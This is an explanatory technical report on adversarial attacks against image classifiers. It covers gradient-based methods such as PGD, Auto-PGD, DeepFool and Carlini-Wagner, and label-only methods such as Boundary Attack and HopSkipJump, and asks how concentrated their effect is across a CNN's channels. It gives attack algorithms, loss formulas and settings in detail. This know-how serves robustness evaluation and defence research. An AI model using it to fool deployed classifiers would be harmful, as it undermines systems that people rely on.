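# How gradient-based and decision-based adversarial attacks spread their effect across a classifier's internal channels

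## Channels, attacks and what "concentrated" can mean

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. In an image classifier, the change passes through many parallel internal signals, called channels, and may do its damage through a few of them or through most of them. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, found both patterns in one small network. Under one attack, replacing three of the sixteen first-layer channels with their attacked versions cut accuracy by more than 90%. Two other attacks needed almost all the channels to do comparable harm. These attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the network, which may affect how widely the damage spreads.

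### From image to label

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A convolutional neural network processes the grid with kernels, small blocks of weights learned during training. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how a kernel scans the input from left to right and top to bottom, multiplying each weight by the value underneath at every position. The sum of those products is one output number. The network then usually applies an activation function, most often the ReLU, max(0, *v*), which turns negative numbers into zero. The grid of outputs from one kernel is a channel.

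A layer has as many channels as it has kernels. Coppola and Lee's network was a ResNet-20, a standard small design, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The network's first layer has sixteen kernels. Each covers three by three pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights, and each processes the image independently of the others. Kernels in the next layer take all sixteen channels as input, so from then on a disturbance in one channel can reach any channel in a later layer.

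At the far end the network has to turn channels into a decision. In ResNet-18, a larger relative, the network averages each channel of the second-to-last layer over all positions and passes the averages to a final linear layer, as Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *CIFS*. Writing *h*ⱼ for the average of channel *j*, the raw score or logit of class *k* is

*z*ₖ = *b*ₖ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼₖ *h*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼₖ is the weight that links channel *j* to class *k* and *b*ₖ is a constant. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Software often converts the logits into probabilities afterwards, but the conversion keeps their order and so never changes the label.

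The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest of the others:

*m*(*x*) = *z*ᵧ(*x*) − max over *k* ≠ *y* of *z*ₖ(*x*).

If a photograph of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck", its margin is 4.1 − 3.6 = 0.5 and the classifier is right. A negative margin means an error. Inputs with a margin of zero form the decision boundary, and images differ in how near they lie to it. In *OTI*, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) use this distance to explain why some images are easier to attack than others: an easy image crosses the boundary in a few steps, and a resistant one takes many more.

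### Adversarial examples and their size

An attacker adds a small change, the perturbation *δ*, to an original input *x*. The result, *x′* = *x* + *δ*, is an adversarial example if the classifier labels *x* correctly but *x′* wrongly. Li and colleagues show a photograph of a bagel that a classifier labels as a piano after a change too faint for people to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose beforehand.

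"Small" needs a measure, and the two most common ones are these:

- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, √(Σ *δ*ᵢ²).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |*δ*ᵢ|.

In an image with only four values, the perturbation (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.06. The perturbation (0.06, 0, 0, 0) has the same ℓ2 norm but twice the ℓ∞ norm, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 would allow only the first. The two norms can differ much more on real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attack that changes each by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit Coppola and Lee set for one of their attacks, produces an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

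The choice of norm also affects how many pixels an attack changes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, orders the usual norms from ℓ0, which yields sparse perturbations, through ℓ1 and ℓ2 to ℓ∞, which yields dense ones. The number of pixels a perturbation changes has little bearing on how many channels it acts through. Every first-layer kernel passes over every pixel, so a change to one pixel can show up in all sixteen channels. Brightening the whole image uniformly changes every pixel, but away from the edges it cancels out in any kernel whose weights sum to zero in each colour.

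### What the attacker can see

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they require. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute derivatives, which give how fast the classifier's error grows as each input value changes. In a score-based attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and get back logits or probabilities, but can estimate the same derivatives by comparing the scores of nearby inputs. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker needs no scores, and instead trains a substitute model, attacks it with gradients and relies on the common finding that examples made against one model often fool another. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label.

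A label query gives much less information than a score query. On a ten-class problem, a score query returns ten numbers, all of which shift a little when the input does. A label query returns one of ten names, which stays the same for any small change that doesn't cross the decision boundary. The label therefore gives information about direction only near the boundary.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a coarser division in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks. White-box attackers know the whole system, black-box attackers can do little more than query it, and gray-box cases lie in between. The taxonomy divides black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based ones and treats transfer attacks separately. Liang and colleagues instead class transfer attacks as gradient-based, because gradients produce the perturbation. That grouping is awkward for a study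 of channels, because a transfer attack follows the derivatives of a substitute model, whose channels need not correspond to those of the attacked model. The term "gradient-based" is therefore most useful when the derivatives come from the attacked model itself.

### What the attack aims for

Attacks also differ in what they optimise, regardless of how much access the attacker has to the model. Cinà and colleagues start from the conflict between maximising the classifier's error and minimising the perturbation. Attack designers resolve this conflict in one of two ways.

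A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size *ε* and makes the loss, a measure of the classifier's error, as high as it can within that size:

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *m*(*x* + *δ*) < 0.

The names vary between papers. "Maximum-confidence" (in a wrong class) and "minimum-confidence" (in the true one) both refer to fixed-budget attacks.

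Fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks leave their examples at different distances from the decision boundary. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), fixed-budget attacks use the entire budget and typically end at the edge of the allowed set. Suppose an image's margin falls from 4 to 0 as the perturbation grows to 2/255, and keeps falling at the same rate. A minimum-distance attack stops just past 2/255, with a margin barely below zero. A fixed-budget attack with *ε* = 8/255 reaches a margin of −12. Real networks are not so linear, but the two attacks still differ in this way in their overshoot, the distance past the boundary as measured by how negative the margin is.

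The attacker's access does not determine the aim, and attacks exist for every combination:

| | Attacker has the model's gradients | Attacker has labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | PGD, Auto-PGD | Bayes Attack |
| Minimum distance | Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump |

The top right cell is the least familiar. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, a method that searches for a wrong label within a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget. Its objective is 0 if the label has changed and −1 if it has not, and the search ends at the first success. The two ways of sorting attacks are therefore independent by definition. But a label-only attacker with a fixed budget still cannot tell whether an input is misclassified by a small or a large margin, and has no reason to continue once the label changes, so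 any overshoot depends on where the search happened to land.

An attack's aim is also separate from how researchers score it. HopSkipJump minimizes the size of the perturbation, yet *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) includes it in a comparison of success rates within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Such scoring is legitimate, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that one run of a minimum-distance attack gives a classifier's accuracy at every budget. But HopSkipJump remains a minimum-distance attack when scored this way, and its examples still lie close to the decision boundary.

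Coppola and Lee used three attacks: Auto-PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump. Only Auto-PGD needed just three channels, and it is also the only one with a fixed budget. Carlini-Wagner has full access to the gradients but still behaved like HopSkipJump, which uses only labels. This is a first reason to doubt that access explains the result.

### Three meanings of "concentrated"

The claim that an attack concentrates its effect in a few channels can mean three things, and researchers have measured all of them.

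It may mean that a few channels change most in value. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, treat each channel as a neuron and define its sensitivity as the average absolute difference between its values on clean images and on their adversarial versions:

*σ*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*D*) ‖*h*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) − *h*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ′)‖₁,

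where *h*ⱼ now stands for the channel's full grid of *D* values, *N* is the number of image pairs and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. They then pick out the channels with the highest *σ*.

"Concentrated" can also mean that a few channels become active that normally are not. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, a channel can be inactive on clean images of cats and active on attacked ones. Yan and colleagues count a channel as active when its magnitude exceeds 1% of the largest magnitude among all channels, and they record how often each channel is active. In a normally trained ResNet-18, they found that clean images strongly and often activated the channels that favour the correct class, whereas attacked images tended to amplify channels that count against it. They also summarize earlier work by Bai and colleagues as showing that adversarial images activate channels more uniformly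 than clean ones do, which suggests spread more than concentration.

In the remaining, causal sense, an attack is concentrated if a few channels produce the error. Coppola and Lee test for this by putting the attacked values of chosen channels into an otherwise clean computation and checking whether the label changes. They object that sensitivity measures mainly show correlations between perturbations and channels and cannot identify which channels make the model fail. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, also intervene, but they disturb a single neuron's output directly and measure how well the model's output withstands it. Their measure locates weak points in a network but does not trace a particular attack's route through it.

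A last layer with three channels and two classes, cat and dog, is enough to separate the three meanings. Let the image show a cat, and let the margin be

*m* = 3 + 0·*h*_A − 1·*h*_B − 5·*h*_C,

where each coefficient is the channel's weight for "cat" minus its weight for "dog". An attack changes the three channels as follows:

| Channel | Clean value | Attacked value | Change | Effect on margin | Margin if only this channel takes its attacked value |
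|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 9.0 | +4.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The clean margin is 1.0 and the attacked margin is −0.7, so the attack succeeds. Channel A accounts for 89% of the total change in value, and only channel B goes from inactive to active. The change in channel C alone flips the label, though it is less than a tenth the size of A's. A defence that held A at its clean value would therefore remove most of the total change but leave the error unchanged.

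Channel A can be connected to the output and still have no effect on the margin. If its weight were 1 for both the "cat" and "dog" logits, the attack would raise each logit by 4 through that channel and leave the margin unchanged. So even under the causal meaning, A's importance depends on which outcome is measured, because A would change the logits considerably without affecting the label.

The sum is this simple only in the last layer, where each channel has one weight per class. A first-layer channel affects the output through every later layer, and its effect depends on the values of the other channels, so experimenters have to run the altered network to measure it. What counts as "few" channels also depends on the layer. Yan and colleagues studied 512 channels near the output of their network, while Coppola and Lee studied 16 at the input end of theirs, where three channels make up almost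 a fifth of the layer.

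## Making examples with gradient-based attacks

Every measure of concentration compares clean images with attacked ones, so the result depends partly on the attack. Gradient-based attacks use the gradient ∇*L*, the derivatives of the loss *L* with respect to the input values.

### The sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest fixed-budget attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single step:

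*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*)).

The attack shifts each input value by *ε* in whichever direction increases the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of *ε* could increase it more, because every value already moves as far as the limit allows in that direction.

Take a linear classifier with two classes and four inputs, whose margin after a perturbation is

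*m* = 0.6 + 3*δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + *δ*₃ + *δ*₄.

All four weights are positive, so the sign method with *ε* = 0.3 subtracts 0.3 from every input. The first input lowers the margin by 0.9 and the other three lower it by 0.3 each. The margin falls by 1.8 in total, to −1.2. An *ε* of 0.1 would have brought it to zero, so two-thirds of the perturbation only pushed the margin further below zero.

In any linear model, the margin falls by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this sum grows with the number of inputs while *ε* stays the same, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with weights averaging 0.01 in size, changing each pixel value by 8/255 can shift a linear score by 0.96.

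The method also works on networks, which are only roughly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and the network mislabelled 87% of the attacked images, giving the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Such high confidence is a sign that the attack overshot the decision boundary, where the true class ties with another and neither can have more than 50%. If an image gets 96.6% for a wrong label, the true class gets at most 3.4%, so the image's margin is below −3.3.

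### Projected gradient descent

The sign method computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, although a network's gradient changes as the image does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a multi-step version, projected gradient descent or PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every small step:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *η* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))).

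Here *η* is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each value to within *ε* of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. For ℓ2 attacks, *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) gives a step that divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking its sign, so input values with larger derivatives change more. To enforce an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than *ε* to length *ε*.

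PGD can start from the clean image or from a random point in the allowed set. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were all similar. In related experiments, though, the perturbations were about as far apart as random points would be, with angles between them close to 90°. Two runs on the same image can therefore reach similar losses with almost unrelated perturbations, which may not act through the same channels.

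The usual loss in PGD is cross-entropy, −log *p*ᵧ, where *p*ᵧ is the probability that the model gives the true class. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−*m*)), so it rises without limit as the margin *m* falls, even below zero. It rises fastest beyond the boundary. Lowering the margin by one unit adds about 0.02 near *m* = 4, 0.5 near the boundary and 0.98 near *m* = −4. Further steps will raise the loss as long as budget remains and the margin can still fall, so the result usually lies well past the boundary.

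Li and colleagues describe PGD as running either for a fixed number of steps or until the label changes. The second version stops within one step of the boundary, so it overshoots little even though it has a budget. If a study reports only that PGD was used, readers can't tell how far its examples overshoot.

### Auto-PGD

PGD's results depend heavily on the step size, which the user has to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed Auto-PGD to choose it automatically. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step, *u*, and then mixes in the previous movement:

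*u* = Π(*x*ₜ + *η* *g*ₜ)

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + 0.75(*u* − *x*ₜ) + 0.25(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁)),

where *g*ₜ is the step direction (the sign of the gradient in an ℓ∞ attack). The last term is momentum, which keeps some of the earlier direction while the steps are still large.

The step size starts at 2*ε*, enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move. The algorithm decides whether to halve it at set checkpoints, which fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the highest-loss point found so far, and at the end the algorithm returns the highest-loss point overall. It therefore discards an example that has barely crossed the boundary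 if it later finds one further past it.

Croce and Hein found that longer runs reached higher final losses, so the number of iterations also affects the overshoot. They also compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD reduced the models' average accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the version of PGD that was most often strongest. Switching Auto-PGD to a loss that Croce and Hein designed had a larger effect, lowering the average to 48.5%.

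Cross-entropy can fail when a model is very confident. Take the earlier photograph of a cat, with logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". Multiplying every logit by 1,000 would leave the label unchanged, but in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of "cat" would round to exactly 1 and the others to 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy would then be zero and PGD could not move. One alternative, which Croce and Hein call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the negative margin, −*m*. It doesn't vanish in this way, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio, removes that dependence:

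DLR = −(*z*ᵧ − max over *k* ≠ *y* of *z*ₖ) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎),

where *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat it is −0.5/5.1, or about −0.10, at either scale. Because DLR measures the gap between classes relative to the spread of the logits, it may favour a different final point from cross-entropy. Two Auto-PGD runs with the same budget can thus differ in overshoot because of the loss alone.

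### DeepFool

The minimum-distance problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from this solution, which moves the input straight to the boundary along the weight vector *w*:

*δ* = −(*m*(*x*) / ‖*w*‖₂²) *w*.

In the example with weights (3, 1, 1, 1), ‖*w*‖₂² is 12, and dividing the margin of 0.6 by 12 gives 0.05. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reduces the margin to zero is therefore −0.05*w*, or −(0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05).

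For a network, DeepFool treats the margin as linear around the current image, jumps to where that approximation puts the boundary, and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary by dividing the logit gap by the length of that gap's gradient, then steps towards the nearest boundary. Since the search often ends on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. In the linear example, this leaves a margin of −0.012, a hundredth of the overshoot from the sign method.

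In the DeepFool paper's experiments on two CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations were about a fifth as long as the sign method's. The paper acknowledges that the procedure is greedy and may miss the nearest boundary point. A small overshoot does not guarantee a small perturbation, because an example can lie just past a distant part of the boundary.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the nearest boundary point by numerical optimisation. "The label must change" is a hard condition to optimise under, so they replace it with a penalty. In the untargeted form, with a confidence parameter *κ*, their ℓ2 attack solves

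minimise ‖*δ*‖₂² + *c* · max(*m*(*x* + *δ*), −*κ*).

The first term penalises large perturbations. The second falls with the margin until the margin reaches −*κ*, then stays constant, so lowering the margin further would increase the first term without reducing the second. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack sets *x* + *δ* = ½(tanh(*v*) + 1) and optimises *v*, which can take any value.

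The constant *c* sets the trade-off between the perturbation's size and the attack's success. In the linear example with *κ* = 0, the best solution has a margin of 0.6 − 6*c* until that reaches zero. At *c* = 0.05 the margin is still 0.3 and the attack fails, while any *c* of 0.1 or more brings it to zero. On a network, if *c* is large, the first steps mostly serve to change the label and do little to limit the perturbation's size, so the search may settle on a solution far from the original input. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest *c* that works, using a binary search that raises *c* after a failure and lowers it after a success. In 70% of the cases they tested, the smallest working *c* gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% it was within 30%.

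They tried seven penalty functions and chose one based on logits. Cross-entropy gave the worst results. Its gradient was about half a million times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the clean image, so no single *c* could suit the whole search. With the logit penalty, the attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.17 on their CIFAR-10 network when aimed at the easiest wrong class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool.

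The confidence parameter *κ* sets the overshoot directly. At *κ* = 0, the value Carlini and Wagner normally used, examples barely cross the boundary. They raised it to test how well examples transfer to another model. Between two handwritten-digit classifiers, the transfer rate rose with *κ*, reaching nearly 100% at *κ* = 20. Carlini-Wagner is especially useful for comparisons because an experimenter can vary the overshoot while keeping the model, norm and algorithm fixed.

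### How norm and aim differ in the linear example

Setting *κ* = 1.2 in the linear example gives a Carlini-Wagner attack with the same overshoot as the sign method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give an ℓ∞ version of DeepFool, which changes every input equally and stops at the boundary. Together with the earlier attacks (and leaving out DeepFool's extra 2%), these cover both norms at both amounts of overshoot:

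| Attack | Perturbation | Final margin | First input's share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign method, *ε* = 0.3 (ℓ∞) | −(0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | −1.2 | 50% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ version | −(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 50% |
| DeepFool, or Carlini-Wagner with *κ* = 0 (ℓ2) | −(0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0 | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner with *κ* = 1.2 (ℓ2) | −(0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | −1.2 | 75% |

An attack's norm determines how its effect is shared among the inputs, while the final margin depends on the attack's aim. In a linear model, an ℓ∞ attack moves all inputs by the same amount, so each input's share of the effect is proportional to its weight. An ℓ2 attack moves each input in proportion to its weight, and the model multiplies that movement by the weight again, so the share is proportional to the weight squared. Because squaring favours large weights, the ℓ2 attack never gives the most important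 input a smaller share than the ℓ∞ attack does.

Coppola and Lee found the opposite ordering in their network's channels, with the ℓ∞ attack's effect more concentrated, which the norm alone does not predict. A convolutional layer could behave differently from the example because each first-layer channel mixes 27 input values at every position. The attacks' different aims may also contribute, because overshoot can let part of a perturbation flip the label alone even if that part has a modest share of the effect.

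### Settings and failed runs

An experimenter must choose the norm, the budget or confidence, the number of steps and the number of restarts. A budget in one norm doesn't translate simply into another. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) reports that Carlini-Wagner perturbations on a CIFAR-10 model had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.42 and an average ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. Changing every input value by 8/255, or about 0.031, gives an ℓ2 norm about four times as large but a smaller ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would therefore exclude many of the Carlini-Wagner examples despite their smaller ℓ2 norm.

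The same paper gives workable Carlini-Wagner settings: 10 rounds of binary search, 500 iterations and a learning rate (the optimiser's step size) of 0.1. They were chosen so that more iterations did not shorten the perturbations. That check matters because a poor minimum-distance run may still change every label, so the success rate alone would not show that its perturbations are too long.

For fixed-budget attacks, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six warning signs that software can detect automatically:

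| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or its computation fails | A model component has no usable derivative, or rounding has erased it | Substitute a simple derivative for that component |
| The loss varies by 10% or more within a tiny distance of the image | Randomness in the model, or noisy gradients | Average the loss over many random draws |
| The final image gets the right label, though an earlier one did not | The software returns the last point instead of the best | Keep the best point of the run |
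| The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last 10 steps | Too few steps, or a bad step size | Add steps or change their size |
| The example fools a substitute model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include every component in the loss |
| The attack fails even with no size limit | The search is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the third fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, from which Coppola and Lee took their attacks. Auto-PGD is less prone to this fault because its algorithm keeps the highest-loss point.

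Vanishing gradients misled researchers into thinking that defensive distillation made networks robust. The defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division afterwards. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits then summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. These large logits made the gradients of the usual loss round to zero, so older attacks failed. The Carlini-Wagner attack works directly on the logits and succeeded on every image.

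Failed attacks are unlikely to explain the difference that Coppola and Lee found between their attacks, because nearly every example changed the network's label. On images that the CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly, accuracy fell to 0% under Auto-PGD, 0.37% under Carlini-Wagner and 1.86% under HopSkipJump. These figures don't show whether Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, the two minimum-distance attacks, found the shortest perturbations.

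### Use in 2025 and 2026

Auto-PGD is now used mainly as part of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein proposed as the minimum test for any new defence. The set contains two forms of Auto-PGD, a minimum-distance attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses scores but not gradients. It does not include DeepFool, an older minimum-distance attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 images for each model it tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes Carlini-Wagner as slower than the sign method but generally more powerful, and as a common benchmark for defences.

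AutoAttack is less convenient for studying channels than for measuring accuracy. An accuracy test can pool the results of its four attacks, because a defence fails on an image if any one of them succeeds. Pooling the examples to study channels would mix those made by fixed-budget attacks with those made by a minimum-distance attack, so an experimenter would have to record which attack made each example before comparing their effects on channels.

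## Making examples with decision-based attacks

Without gradients, an attacker must infer a direction from where the label changes. The search therefore has to stay close to the decision boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out. Decision-based attacks usually start with a perturbation large enough to cause an error and then shrink it.

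### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the first effective attack of this kind for large image classifiers. The untargeted version starts from an image of random pixels, which the classifier will almost always label differently from the original. A targeted attack starts from a real image of the target class. Each iteration then tries two moves:

- **A sideways move.** The attack draws random Gaussian noise, scales it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original, and adjusts it so that this distance stays the same.
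- **An inward move.** If the new point is still misclassified, the attack takes a short step straight towards the original and queries the label again.

The attack discards any move that restores the correct label. Over many iterations, the image drifts along the boundary and gets closer to the original.

The attack also adjusts its own step sizes. Close to a flat boundary, about half of sideways moves should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over the length of a step, so the attack shortens the step. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way and has converged when that step approaches zero.

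Brendel and colleagues compared the resulting perturbations with those of the two gradient-based minimum-distance attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The sizes below are medians over images of the mean squared change per input value. The last two columns count how often each attack ran ResNet-50, a large network, forwards to get a prediction or backwards to get a gradient:

| Attack | Size on CIFAR-10 | Size on ResNet-50 | Forward passes | Backward passes |
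|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,200,000 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, these sizes correspond to ℓ2 norms of about 0.13, 0.15 and 0.13. The Boundary Attack thus matched the gradient-based attacks while using only predicted labels, but it needed over a million queries per image on ResNet-50. It is less certain which of the two gradient-based attacks finds smaller perturbations. Carlini and Wagner had reported that DeepFool's perturbations on their CIFAR-10 network were five times as long as those from their own attack, while Brendel and colleagues found them slightly shorter on the same network. Brendel and colleagues used the DeepFool code in Foolbox and reported medians instead of means, which may explain some of the disagreement.

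Perturbations of similar size can differ. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, it converged to two different solutions at about the same distance from the original. An experimenter who measured channels after a single run would see the effect of only one solution.

### HopSkipJump

When the Boundary Attack rejects a move, it learns nothing about where to go next. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed an attack that uses the labels on both sides of the boundary to estimate a direction. For an untargeted attack, they mix the original image with uniform random noise and increase the share of noise until the label changes. The starting perturbation is therefore partly noise and partly a fading of the original image. The attack then repeats three steps:

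1. It runs a binary search on the line between the misclassified image and the original, and keeps the last misclassified point before the boundary.
2. It queries the labels of random points around that boundary point and combines them into an estimate of the gradient's direction.
3. It moves in the estimated direction, away from the boundary and into the misclassified region. The step length at iteration *t* is the current distance from the original divided by √*t*, and the attack halves it until the new point is misclassified.

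The binary search leaves very little overshoot. For ℓ2 attacks in *d* dimensions, Chen and colleagues stop the search when the remaining interval is *d*^(−3/2) of the line's length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the search takes 18 queries and ends within about six millionths of the line's length from the boundary.

The second step is the core of the method. Let φ be +1 for a misclassified input and −1 for a correctly classified one. At a boundary point *x*, the attack draws *B* random directions *u*₁, …, *u*_B of length 1 and computes

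*g* = (1/*B*) Σ φ(*x* + *ρu*_b) *u*_b,

where *ρ* is a small probe radius. Directions that lead to an error enter the sum with a plus sign and the others with a minus sign. Their components along the boundary tend to cancel, while those across it add up, so *g* points roughly the way the margin falls fastest.

The binary search stops slightly past the boundary, so more probes may fall on one side than the other. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average of the φ values from each one and dividing by *B* − 1 instead of *B*. If every probe got the same label, the corrected estimate would be zero, while the original formula would return an average of random directions.

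Two theorems support the method, under different assumptions. The first is about an idealised attack that has the true gradient. It assumes a two-class model with a smooth margin whose gradient never vanishes at the boundary, and step lengths that shrink as *t*^(−*q*) for some *q* strictly between ½ and 1. Under these conditions, the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal goes to zero. The attack then approaches a stationary point, where, to first order, small moves along the boundary no longer bring the image closer to the original. This point may not be the closest boundary point to the original. The published algorithm uses *q* = ½, just outside the range the theorem covers.

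The second theorem concerns the estimate. It bounds the cosine of the angle between the *average* estimate and the true gradient:

cos ≥ 1 − 9*L*²*ρ*²*d*² / (8‖∇*m*‖²),

where *L* limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place. As *ρ* shrinks, the bound approaches 1, so the estimate points the right way on average. The factor *d*² is the reason Chen and colleagues make the radius proportional to 1/*d*. The theorem gives no limit on how far a single estimate, made from a finite number of probes, may stray from the average.

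The ℓ2 version of the attack moves along *g* and then returns towards the original in a straight line. The ℓ∞ version moves every input value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in *g*, and returns by clipping each value to within a shrinking distance of its original value.

Chen and colleagues tested the untargeted attack on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the same depth of network that Coppola and Lee used. The median perturbation shrank considerably with more queries:

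| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.023 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

### The noise in the estimated direction

A calculation original to this report gives the accuracy of one estimate for a CIFAR-10 image. It assumes that the boundary is flat around the probes and that the search has landed exactly on it.

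In high dimensions, a rescaled random direction behaves almost like a vector of independent standard normal values, and rescaling does not change angles. If the first coordinate axis is perpendicular to the boundary, a probe's label depends only on the sign of its first coordinate, and multiplying the probe by φ makes that coordinate positive. The average of the resulting coordinate is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π), or about 0.80.

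The label carries no information about the other *d* − 1 coordinates. Each of them averages out to a random value with variance 1/*B*, so their squares sum to about (*d* − 1)/*B*. The expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore approximately

cos ≈ √(2/π) / √(2/π + (*d* − 1)/*B*) = 1 / √(1 + π(*d* − 1)/(2*B*)).

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive a more general formula for classifiers whose labels are partly random, and it reduces to this one when the labels are fixed. With *d* = 3,072, it gives:

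| Probes | Expected cosine | Angle from the true gradient | Noise as a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 82° | 98% |
| 707 | 0.36 | 69° | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 35° | 33% |

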